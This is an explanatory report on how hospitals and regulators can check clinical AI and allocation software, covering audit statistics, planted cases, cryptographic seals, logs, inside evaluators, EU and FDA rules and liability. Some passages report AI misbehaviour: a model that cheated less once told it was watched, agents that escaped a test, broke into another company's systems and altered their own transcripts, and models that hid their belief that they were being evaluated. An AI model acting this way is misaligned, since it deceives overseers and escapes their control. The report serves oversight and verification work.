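Without an algorithm, people often do the rationing, and their decisions can be harder to check. In the early 1960s, a hospital in Seattle had too few dialysis machines for everyone with kidney failure, and an anonymous committee of local citizens chose who would live. Its members considered marital status, income and churchgoing. The public learned this mainly from Shana Alexander's 1962 article in *Life*. Nobody could rerun the committee's decisions on the same patients, with a higher income for one of them, to see whether it would have chosen differently.

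Anyone can do that with a written formula. For years, the equations that US laboratories used to estimate kidney function raised the result for Black patients, by 15.9% in one common version. A patient could start to build up waiting time for a transplant once the estimate fell to 20. A Black patient with an estimate of 18 before the adjustment would get

18 × 1.159 ≈ 20.9

and had to wait until their kidneys got worse. Because the equation was public and the laboratory results were on file, hospitals could work out when each patient would have qualified without it. The US transplant network ordered them to do so in January 2023. By March 2024, hospitals had corrected the waiting times of more than 14,300 Black patients by an average of about two years, the Associated Press reported.

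Designers can also simulate a rule on past patients before anyone uses it, then compare the forecast with the actual results once it is in use. In March 2023, the network introduced a new points system for donated lungs. Monitoring soon showed that patients with blood type O were getting fewer transplants than they should, and the network changed the points that September.

Staff may also prefer a formula to a manager's discretion. The American Nurses Association's *INNO innovation in nurse scheduling* describes a scheduling program that a nurse wrote for his own hospital. It cut the time his manager spent on a schedule from more than 12 hours to two minutes. Nurses' satisfaction with the schedule improved by 56%, and they perceived 30% less bias. Cleveland Clinic uses staffing software from Palantir, and the chief nursing officer of its main campus says it is quicker and more accurate than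 the old process of gathering information by hand.

These advantages depend on who can see the rule. The kidney equations were in medical journals, and the lung rules are public. The cost-based score and nH Predict belong to companies, and De Liban had to go to court to learn how Arkansas set his clients' hours. Publication alone is not enough, since laboratories used race-adjusted kidney equations for about two decades before the transplant network banned them. But publishing a rule gives people something specific to dispute. If the ward's software had to publish that it now counts 5.5 hours per patient instead of 6, the nurses could question the change.

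## What would make an AI's report checkable?

Publishing a rule lets people dispute it, but they still need evidence that the software followed it and used correct figures. Methods for getting that evidence range from a finger-prick test that takes a minute to a cryptographic proof that takes roughly 70 times as much computing as producing the answer. Each method establishes something narrower than "the report is true", so the right one depends on the claim being checked.

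### A second measurement

When a glucose sensor shows 65, its user can prick a finger and test the blood with a meter and a disposable strip. The sensor estimates glucose from fluid under the skin, so pressure on the sensor or a bad lot of sensors does not affect the meter. But the comparison exposes only large errors. The international standard for home meters requires 95% of readings to fall within 15% of the laboratory value when glucose is 100 or higher, so a true 120 may appear as 102 or 138. If the sensor shows 65 and the meter shows 180, at least one of them is wrong, but a sensor reading of 110 beside a meter reading of 125 proves little.

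The check fails if an error in the meter's reading can carry over to the sensor. Users calibrate some sensors by entering a fingerstick result. If a user has fruit juice on the finger, that result will be falsely high. Calibrating with it will make the sensor read too high as well, so the two readings will match even though both are wrong.

A second instrument has to be immune to the fault that staff suspect in the first, and even instruments that work on different principles can share a fault. A nurse who doubts a pulse oximeter can send arterial blood for analysis, which removes any error caused by the skin. But some blood gas analyzers measure the pressure of dissolved oxygen and calculate the saturation from it. In carbon monoxide poisoning that pressure can be normal, and an ordinary oximeter reads hemoglobin carrying carbon monoxide as hemoglobin carrying oxygen, so both instruments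 may show about 98% when the true saturation is 70%. A co-oximeter can distinguish the two kinds of hemoglobin because it measures the blood's absorption of light at more wavelengths.

In radiotherapy, staff can place a small radiation detector on the patient's skin and compare its reading with the expected dose. In 2005, a computer crash at a New York hospital prevented the settings for a beam-shaping device from being saved. The hospital treated Scott Jerome-Parks, who had tongue cancer, with the device wide open on three days, as Walt Bogdanich reported in *The New York Times* in 2010. A physicist found the error when she ran a test after the third treatment. A detector on the patient would probably have revealed it on the first day, though only after one overdose.

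Such a detector needs enough range to measure an overdose. In Tyler, the physicist's first instrument saturated, as the Therac-25's own had. The expected dose also has to be right. If a physician prescribes twice the proper dose and the machine delivers it, the detector's reading will match the prescription.

### Random audit

No instrument can check a program's report that it read a whole chart, and checking every such report by hand could take as long as doing the work. Waiting for complaints is a poor alternative because, as Joyce and colleagues point out, clinical AI tools are largely invisible to patients and families, who are often the first to notice harm in ordinary care. A hospital can instead draw a random sample of reports and check each one thoroughly.

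Let p be the share of reports that are false. The chance that one randomly chosen report is true is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all true is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one false report, the hospital needs

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.95, and therefore (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

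If 5% of reports are false, n is 59. If 1% are false, it is 299. A quick approximation is 3 ÷ p.

This assumes that auditors recognize every false report they examine. If they recognize only a share s, then p × s replaces p in the formula:

| Share of reports that are false | Audits needed if auditors recognize all | Audits needed if auditors recognize 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 49 |
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
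| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

At 20 minutes each, 59 audits take about 20 hours and 299 take about 100. Looking for misreports that occur once in a thousand cases would take about 1,000 hours, so random audit is a poor way to find rare but deadly errors. Small batches need somewhat fewer audits. If exactly 5 of 100 reports are false, 45 audits are enough.

If none of 59 sampled reports is false, that is good evidence that fewer than 5% of all reports are false, but some still could be. If one of the 59 is false, the overall rate could be well below 1% or as high as about 9%.

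The calculation also fails if the system can tell which cases people will audit. If a hospital audits only daytime reports and the software misreports only at night, no number of audits will reveal it. An AI agent may pick up on subtler signs. In the experiment where a model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% after it was told that the environment measured its behavior, 8 audits would have been enough to expose the cheating at the first rate, and 42 at the second.

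The safest procedure is to draw the sample after the system has filed its reports. The hospital stores a copy of the day's reports where the software cannot change them, and then someone outside the vendor uses random numbers to pick the cases.

### Planted cases and silent trials

A tester who plants a case already knows the right answer, whereas in a random audit someone has to work it out for each case. Lavinda recommends testing with pairs, a verified case and a copy with exactly one fact changed, each in a fresh conversation. The verified case is necessary because a program that objects to everything would catch every planted error.

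Lavinda cites a test of this kind by Omar and colleagues, who added one fabricated detail to clinical cases that physicians had validated. The test covered 5,400 outputs from six models. Under default instructions, the models repeated or elaborated on the false detail 50% to 82.7% of the time. An instruction meant to prevent this lowered the rate, but not to zero.

Medical laboratories in the United States have worked with planted cases for decades. Outside programs periodically send them samples with known values, which staff are supposed to test the same way as patients' samples. But staff can usually tell which samples come from the program and may take more care with them. An AI system may likewise detect a fictitious patient whose chart is unusually tidy. Planted cases also test only for the kinds of error that the testers thought to include.

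Planted cases can be dangerous in a live allocation system because it might assign a real bed to a fictitious patient. The hospital has to intercept the output before anyone acts on it and remove the case from the records afterwards.

In a silent trial, the software runs on data from real patients as they arrive, but clinicians do not see its output. The hospital records each prediction and later compares it with the outcome. This keeps the software's alarms from influencing treatment and distorting the results. However, clinicians still treat patients they recognize as ill, which can prevent a predicted outcome and make a correct prediction look wrong.

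Comparing a model's scores with local outcomes can reveal poor performance. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the scores of Epic's widely used sepsis model with the outcomes of the hospital's patients. At the threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis, even though it would have triggered an alert in 18% of all stays.

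A silent trial cannot show how staff will respond to the software once they can see it. It also cannot fully test an allocation system, because if the hospital denies a patient a bed that the software would have given them, nobody learns how the patient would have fared in it. Silent trials also raise an ethical difficulty, because someone has to decide in advance whether to tell staff if the software correctly flags a dying patient.

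Test results apply only to the version tested. Joyce and colleagues warn that frequent software updates may change the risks, so a hospital needs a way to know whether the vendor is still running the version that passed.

### Sealing the rule before the decision

Cryptography can show that an organization has not changed its decision rule or its records after the fact. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, explains how to use it to give automated decisions "procedural regularity", which roughly means that the same announced procedure governs every case and that nobody designed it to disadvantage a particular person.

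The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string that serves as a fingerprint. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same fingerprint. An organization can therefore commit itself to a file without revealing it by publishing the fingerprint.

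Suppose an intensive care unit has one free bed and two patients who need it. Its rule is to add each patient's scores for severity and expected benefit, each from 0 to 10, and give the bed to the patient with the higher total.

1. Before using the rule, the hospital publishes a fingerprint of the rule combined with a long random number. It keeps both secret. Without the random number, an outsider could compute fingerprints for every plausible rule and see which one matched.
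2. The hospital publishes fingerprints of the inputs in the same way. Patient A has scores of 8 and 6, and patient B has scores of 7 and 6.
3. The software gives the bed to patient A, by 14 points to 13.
4. The hospital produces a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematical evidence that the decision follows from the sealed rule and inputs. Anyone with the fingerprints can check the proof without learning the rule or the scores.
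5. If patient B's family disputes the decision, an auditor can require the hospital to hand over the rule, the scores and the random numbers. The auditor recomputes the fingerprints to confirm that they match.

A rule that breaks ties by lottery needs one more safeguard, because the hospital could otherwise repeat the draw until its preferred patient won. The hospital can seal a secret number in advance and combine it with a public random number that someone else draws later.

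Now suppose a blood test had come back an hour earlier but had not reached the software, and patient B's severity should have been 9. Patient B's true total was 15, so the bed went to the wrong patient. The proof is still valid, because 14 is more than 13.

| Fault | Does the proof expose it? | What else could expose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The software gives the bed to the patient with the lower total | Yes | An auditor who repeats the sum |
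| Someone changes the rule or a score after the decision | Yes, because the fingerprint no longer matches | An older copy held elsewhere |
| A score was wrong when the hospital sealed it | No | The laboratory's own record, or a fresh examination |
| Staff never entered a third patient | No | The emergency department's list of patients waiting |
| The hospital left a second free bed off the list | No | A count of the beds |
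| The rule treats one group unfairly | No | Health outcomes by group |

The seal is still useful when the score is wrong. The hospital cannot change patient B's 7 to a 5 without being detected to make the decision look clearer, so an investigator can compare the 7 with the time on the laboratory result and find out where the delay occurred.

A formula this short often doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof. If the auditor may see the rule and the scores, opening the seals and repeating the sum takes less work and is easier to understand. The proof is useful when the rule is a trade secret or the patients' data must stay private.

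### Logs and trusted hardware

A hospital makes thousands of decisions, and it can use fingerprints to link their records in an append-only log, to which people can add but from which they cannot remove anything unnoticed. Each entry's fingerprint covers both the new record and the previous fingerprint:

h(n) = H(record n, h(n − 1))

Altering record 40 therefore changes every fingerprint from the 40th onward. This protects the log only if someone outside the vendor keeps a recent fingerprint. Otherwise the vendor could rewrite record 40 and recompute those fingerprints.

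AI agents have tried to alter their own records. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes METR's investigation of agents that escaped from a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had researched how to forge, edit or delete their transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed more skilful ones. Separate software should therefore write an AI's log to a place the AI cannot reach.

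Hardware attestation can show which program ran. A chip computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. A hospital can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the version it tested. If the fingerprint also covers the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), the vendor cannot swap in a cheaper model without changing the fingerprint. Attestation usually adds little computing time.

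It does require trust in the chip. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue showed that a device costing less than $1,000 could extract such keys from servers by intercepting traffic between the processor and the memory. The attack requires physical access, so it is less of a concern for a hospital worried about outside hackers than for one that distrusts its vendor, who may own the server.

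### What a proof costs for a large model

A zero-knowledge proof of a model's computation does not depend on trusting the chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives figures for a test on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token.

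| Step | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Committing to the model | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 72 times the GPU time of ordinary use, and 94 times under the heaviest load tested |
| Storing a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds |

Proving every answer would take too much computing for most hospital software, but a hospital could ask for proofs of a random sample. Suppose it sends 100,000 requests a month, keeps every answer, and then asks the vendor to prove 299 chosen at random. If each proof takes 72 times as much computing as a usual answer, the proofs would add about 22% to the vendor's computing. If another model had written 1% of the answers, the vendor would have a 95% chance of failing to prove at least one of the 299. Checking all the proofs would take about an hour and a half.

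Methods that need less computation offer weaker guarantees. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) builds verification on techniques that some services already use to hide a customer's data. In a test on a model with 7 billion parameters, one of its methods was about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge method at the time.

FlashProve itself still needs checking. Its developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the protocol's security. But according to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

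A valid proof can show that the promised model wrote "no drug allergies" in response to a particular text, but not whether the patient has any. The hospital would still have to compare that text with the chart.

### Inspectors inside the company

Some claims, such as a company's claim that its safeguards work, are too broad to check with a sample or a proof. Evaluators can investigate these from inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces employee-like access for a team of six from METR, which the company compares to bank examiners working inside the largest banks. Anthropic wants evaluators with expertise in testing advanced models and no equity in the company. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories.

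Access to private documents can reveal what a public report leaves out. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it called an overall speedup of more than two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

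Outsiders then have to trust the evaluator. Under the terms of that review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. When a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions in a related METR report, Anthropic refused to provide the redacted text. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, conceded in the reply that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

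AI companies also decide how much access to give outside assessors. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make standardized safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. Hospital vendors could avoid this problem more easily, because many of their claims are narrow. An inspector can test "the program opened every note in 99% of charts" much more easily than a promise that the software is "safe and responsible".

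METR and the other evaluators study advanced AI models, so their work reveals little about any particular hospital product. An inspector with similar access to a staffing vendor could find out why the vendor's score for a patient's need had fallen from 6 hours to 5.5, and whether anyone had objected.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model represents the information it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. If people could interpret these, they might learn what the model had detected without relying on what it wrote.

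In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to turn an activation into a written description, and a second copy to reconstruct the original numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

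The researchers used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and other methods supported the finding. This is a direct problem for planted cases. In a hospital, a similar tool might show that a model had registered that a scan was missing even though its answer described one, but nobody appears to have tested this on a clinical product.

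The training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or understandable. A description may contain a false detail and still allow a good reconstruction if the rest carries enough information. The method also cannot correct a false input.

Lindsey argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that such tools are becoming more important because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic already uses monitors that translate internal activity, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

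Reading a model's activations requires access to its internals, which companies that sell closed models do not normally give customers. A hospital using such a model would have to rely on the vendor's monitor, though it could test that monitor with planted cases.

### Matching the check to the claim

The cheapest adequate check is often an ordinary one. Hospitals need cryptography mainly when a vendor will not reveal its rule or its model.

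| Claim | Cheapest adequate check | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Glucose is 65" | A fingerstick with clean hands | Small errors and rapid changes |
| "The machine delivered the planned dose" | A detector on the patient | Whether the plan was right |
| "I read the whole chart" | An access log kept by separate software, and the text sent to the model | Whether the notes affected the answer |
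| "The referral went through" | The clinic's own list, for a random sample or for every urgent case | Rare failures outside the sample |
| "I notice contradictions in a chart" | Planted pairs that differ in one fact | Kinds of error that nobody planted |
| "My sepsis alarms are accurate here" | A silent trial, repeated after major updates | How staff respond to the alarms |
| "I chose this because of the low blood pressure" | Repeated runs with the blood pressure changed | The cause in cases that nobody reran |
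| "I followed the allocation rule" | An auditor who reruns the sealed rule on the sealed inputs, or a zero-knowledge proof if these must stay secret | Whether the inputs were true and the rule was fair |
| "I assigned every available bed" | A separate count of the beds | Whether the right patients got them |
| "The promised model wrote this answer" | Hardware attestation, or proofs for a random sample if the hospital distrusts the server's owner | Whether the answer is correct |
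| "Our safeguards work" | Inspectors with inside access and a specific claim to test | Evidence that the company redacts |

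## What does the law require, and who answers when oversight fails?

Independent checks take money and staff time, so hospitals and vendors are more likely to adopt them when a law requires them or when neglecting them could lead to a lawsuit. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight, but the duties do not yet apply to medical devices. In the United States, the FDA decides which software to regulate partly by whether a clinician can review the software's advice. Several states require a doctor to review insurers' denials. Courts decide who pays for an injury.

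### The five duties in Article 14

The AI Act's main oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems. Medical AI is generally high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment meets both conditions.

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. The manufacturer must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to do five things:

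1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies. A radiologist might need to know that bleed-detection software often misses small bleeds near the skull.
2. Stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations.
3. Interpret the output correctly. A nurse who sees a sepsis score of 7 has to know whether it means a 7% risk or 7 points out of 10.
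4. Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For a norepinephrine pump, that would usually mean continuing at a preset rate.

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to do these things, but it does not set a minimum share of errors they must catch. The second duty, to remain aware of automation bias, is the weakest because a person can be aware of the bias and still have it. The physicians in the Lahore trial had AI training and still did much worse when the advice contained errors.

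The manufacturer may build oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both, so much of the work can pass to the hospital. *EU AI Act human oversight* notes that Article 26(2) requires the hospital to give its overseers competence, training, authority and support. The list does not mention time, one of the four conditions in the commentary that Duke Health summarizes, although "support" could be read to include it.

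Article 14 of the EU AI Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Medical AI has no equivalent rule, even for a decision to withdraw treatment.

### When the duties reach medical devices

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk AI because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For medical devices, the rules now apply from August 2, 2028, instead of August 2, 2027.

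| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where existing product law can replace some AI Act duties |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules start for uses on the AI Act's own list |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules start for medical devices |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

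The AI Act's own list includes systems for triaging emergency patients and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services. Some allocation systems will therefore come under Article 14 eight months before insulin pumps do. Software that only divides nursing hours among wards may not be on the list.

Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model, so it also applies to units sold later. If a company first sells an AI-controlled ventilator in July 2028, it could still sell the same model in 2032 without meeting Article 14. But software changes often, and a major update could end the exemption.

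The Commission may also limit some duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, including Article 14, where device law protects patients at least as well. The hospital's duty to assign competent overseers would remain, because it is in Article 26.

In December 2025, the European Commission (2025) proposed a broader exemption as part of a reform of device law that would also have changed the AI Act's list of product laws. According to *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, a guide by the law firm Gleiss Lutz, most of the AI Act would no longer have applied directly to medical devices, though the Commission would have had to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when writing device rules. In May 2026, the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament agreed to keep medical devices fully within the AI Act and to move only machinery out.

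The question of whether to move the AI requirements into device law may return as that law is reformed. MedTech Europe, the device industry's association, says Parliament had wanted the move, and it calls the reform "the critical vehicle" for its remaining concerns. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the public health committee's version largely keeps the Commission's proposal. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026).

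The Omnibus weakened a training duty that already applies to hospitals. Organizations that use AI previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood it sufficiently. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, but do not have to guarantee any particular level of it.

### The FDA's test of independent review

In 2016, the US 21st Century Cures Act removed some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Software that meets four criteria is exempt, so the FDA does not review it before sale. Software that does not meet all four is not banned, but it remains subject to the FDA's device rules.

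*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) gives the agency's explanation of the criteria. The software must not analyze medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work with medical information of the kind clinicians discuss, and it must support a health professional's decision without directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

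Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the agency's document, includes many examples:

| What the software does | FDA's treatment | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient fits the guideline | Not a device | The clinician has the time and information to review it |
| Estimates future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | It gives one output, but otherwise meets the criteria |
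| Estimates the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Device | The decision is urgent |
| Alerts staff to possible sepsis | Device | It gives a specific, urgent warning |
| Suggests follow-up after a mammogram without adequately disclosing its inputs | Device | The clinician cannot review the basis |
| Highlights an abnormality on a scan | Device | It analyzes an image |

The FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is not binding. The agency issued it on January 6, 2026, and reissued it with a small correction on January 29. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual for the FDA to make such significant changes without asking for public comment.

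The main change favors developers. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single recommendation generally counted as a device, because the FDA thought it directed the clinician. The agency now intends not to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. An example is a program that recommends one antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier prescriptions.

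For urgent decisions the result is unchanged, but the FDA moved the restriction from the third criterion to the fourth. The agency reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that automation bias increases under time pressure. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still does not define "time-critical". The FDA's examples do not settle the meaning, because they include both a forecast of cardiovascular events in the next 24 hours, which is clearly urgent, and software that predicts hospitalization for heart failure from daily readings.

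An opaque model can pass the FDA's test. The agency asks for a plain-language account of the general method, the data and the validation results, however complex or proprietary the software is. It also recommends showing patient-specific information, including any missing or corrupted inputs. The guidance gives the example of a mammography program trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. The program failed because its users, though they had enough time, could not tell which parts of the record it used, whether the developer had tested it on separate data, or which variables had mattered most for the patient.

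This test checks whether clinicians have the materials for a review, not how well they review. Under the guidance, developers "may need" usability testing in some cases, but there is no minimum rate for catching errors. A language model could list the variables that supposedly mattered most, but the list might not reflect what actually determined its output. The medical students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment often did worse when the advice was wrong, even with an explanation to read.

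The FDA does not examine exempt software before it is sold, on the grounds that a clinician can review its advice. This makes the clinician a more important safeguard, even if nobody has measured how often clinicians notice a given program's mistakes.

### What counts as human review of a denial

Some states regulate what an insurer's reviewer must do. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make those decisions, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. An insurer's software may not base its determination solely on data about a group, and the state can inspect the software.

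Under Arizona's law, which took effect in mid-2026, a medical director must personally review each denial that involves medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on another source's recommendation. Texas went further in September 2025 by prohibiting companies that review claims from using an automated system to make such a denial "wholly or partly", though they may use one for administrative work and fraud detection. How courts will interpret "partly" is uncertain. A reviewer who sees the software's predicted length of stay before deciding has arguably let the software make part of the decision.

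A doctor's signature alone would not satisfy the California or Arizona standard. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022 with the help of a program that flagged mismatches between tests and diagnoses. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, or about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes per request, the reviews would have taken 50,000 hours, which would require more than 150 doctors working full time for those two months. Cigna said that the program sped up payment for common, inexpensive services and did not deny anyone care, because patients had already received it.

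These state laws leave out many patients. Federal law generally keeps states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans, so the laws would not have covered the patients in the UnitedHealth lawsuit. States also cannot regulate plans that employers fund themselves, which cover about two-thirds of Americans with insurance through work. Medicare separately requires a physician or other appropriate professional to review denials based on medical necessity.

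Another definition of human involvement comes from Europe's data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that seriously affect a person. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score calculated by a German company was itself an automated decision if a bank drew strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, a hospital committee that almost always follows an automated ranking might not count as meaningful human involvement.

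### Rules and practice

Hospitals and vendors have not always followed existing rules. The FDA's 2022 guidance listed sepsis alerts as devices. By then, hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's sepsis model, which had no FDA authorization. The agency first authorized an AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, made by Prenosis, in April 2024.

Hospitals also differ in how much they know about their own tools. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* that about 65% of US hospitals in a 2023 survey used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had checked for bias. Clinicians at hospitals that hadn't made these checks would have trouble understanding the system's limits, the first duty in Article 14, because nobody there had measured them.

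The right to disregard an output is also far from universal. Some nurses told National Nurses United that they lack it for the software that scores their patients' needs. Even in Europe, some of these systems may fall outside the high-risk class, in which case no one would have to give nurses that right.

### Liability for following and for overriding

US malpractice law is mostly based on negligence. The patient has to show that a clinician fell below the standard of care, roughly what a reasonably competent colleague would have done, and that this caused the injury. A physician can be liable for following wrong advice from an AI if a competent colleague would have noticed the error, or for overriding correct advice if the decision was unreasonable given what they knew.

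W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen concluded in *JAMA* in 2019 that the legally safest course for a physician was to give standard care, whatever the AI recommended. That encourages physicians to use AI only to confirm what they already planned, which limits its benefit when it correctly recommends something unusual.

In an experiment published in 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults, as potential jurors, to read about a physician who accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose and whose patient was then harmed. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice more favorably than those who rejected it. When it recommended a nonstandard dose, physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care gained no comparable protection. Jurors may therefore be more willing to accept reliance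 on AI than the legal analysis suggests.

A later experiment found that people judged a radiologist more harshly for dismissing a correct AI warning than for missing something the AI had also missed. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025), writing in *NEJM AI*, asked 1,334 US adults about a radiologist whom a patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or lung cancer. In the bleed case, 56% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty when no AI was involved. This rose to 73% when the radiologist had dismissed an AI's correct flag. When the AI had also missed the bleed, it was 50%, not significantly different from the result without AI. The lung cancer case produced a similar gap, with 79% when the AI had found the cancer and 64% when it had missed it.

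Agreeing with a mistaken AI gives a radiologist little reliable protection, and disagreeing with a correct one leaves the radiologist considerably worse off. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms reduced the penalty for disagreeing in the bleed case. A hospital that keeps no record of false alarms would leave its radiologists without that defense.

Participants in both experiments read short descriptions online, whereas real jurors hear experts and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury. Both experiments also began with an injured patient, so they reveal little about cases where a physician follows a false alarm and orders an unnecessary test. Patients are less likely to sue in those cases.

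The hospital can be liable too, for its employees' negligence or for carelessly choosing or maintaining a tool. Suing the developer is often harder. US courts have disagreed about whether software is a "product" under product liability law, and a developer can argue that the physician was responsible for the final decision. A 2008 Supreme Court decision blocks most state-law claims over devices that pass premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Most AI devices reach the market through a less demanding review, which gives developers much weaker protection. Contracts may also limit what a hospital can recover from a vendor.

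A revised EU Product Liability Directive will soon make it easier to bring claims against developers. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. An injured patient will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was negligent. A court can presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once Article 14 applies to devices, an override that does not work could help a patient win such a case.

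### The dispute over "clinician in the loop"

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *BMJ*, 2026) argues that the usual approach to oversight shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. In its example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid lump by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Following the tool could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it takes extra documentation and a conversation to reassure the patient, and if the tool was right, the doctor may be liable for a delayed cancer diagnosis.

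Suppose a tool flags 100 lumps that physicians consider harmless, and 4 of them are cancer. If the physicians follow every flag, 96 patients have a biopsy they did not need. If they override every flag, 4 patients get a late diagnosis. Nearly all the legal risk comes from those 4, so a physician worried about being sued would follow a tool that was wrong 24 times out of 25. The developer could reduce false alarms, but it does not pay for the biopsies.

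Toro-Tobon and colleagues also object that the approach assumes clinicians can reliably catch a complex system's errors while caring for patients. Regulation addresses this problem unevenly. In their account, diagnostic AI in radiology is regulated as a medical device, but risk scores in emergency departments and general-purpose chatbots in primary care often are not.

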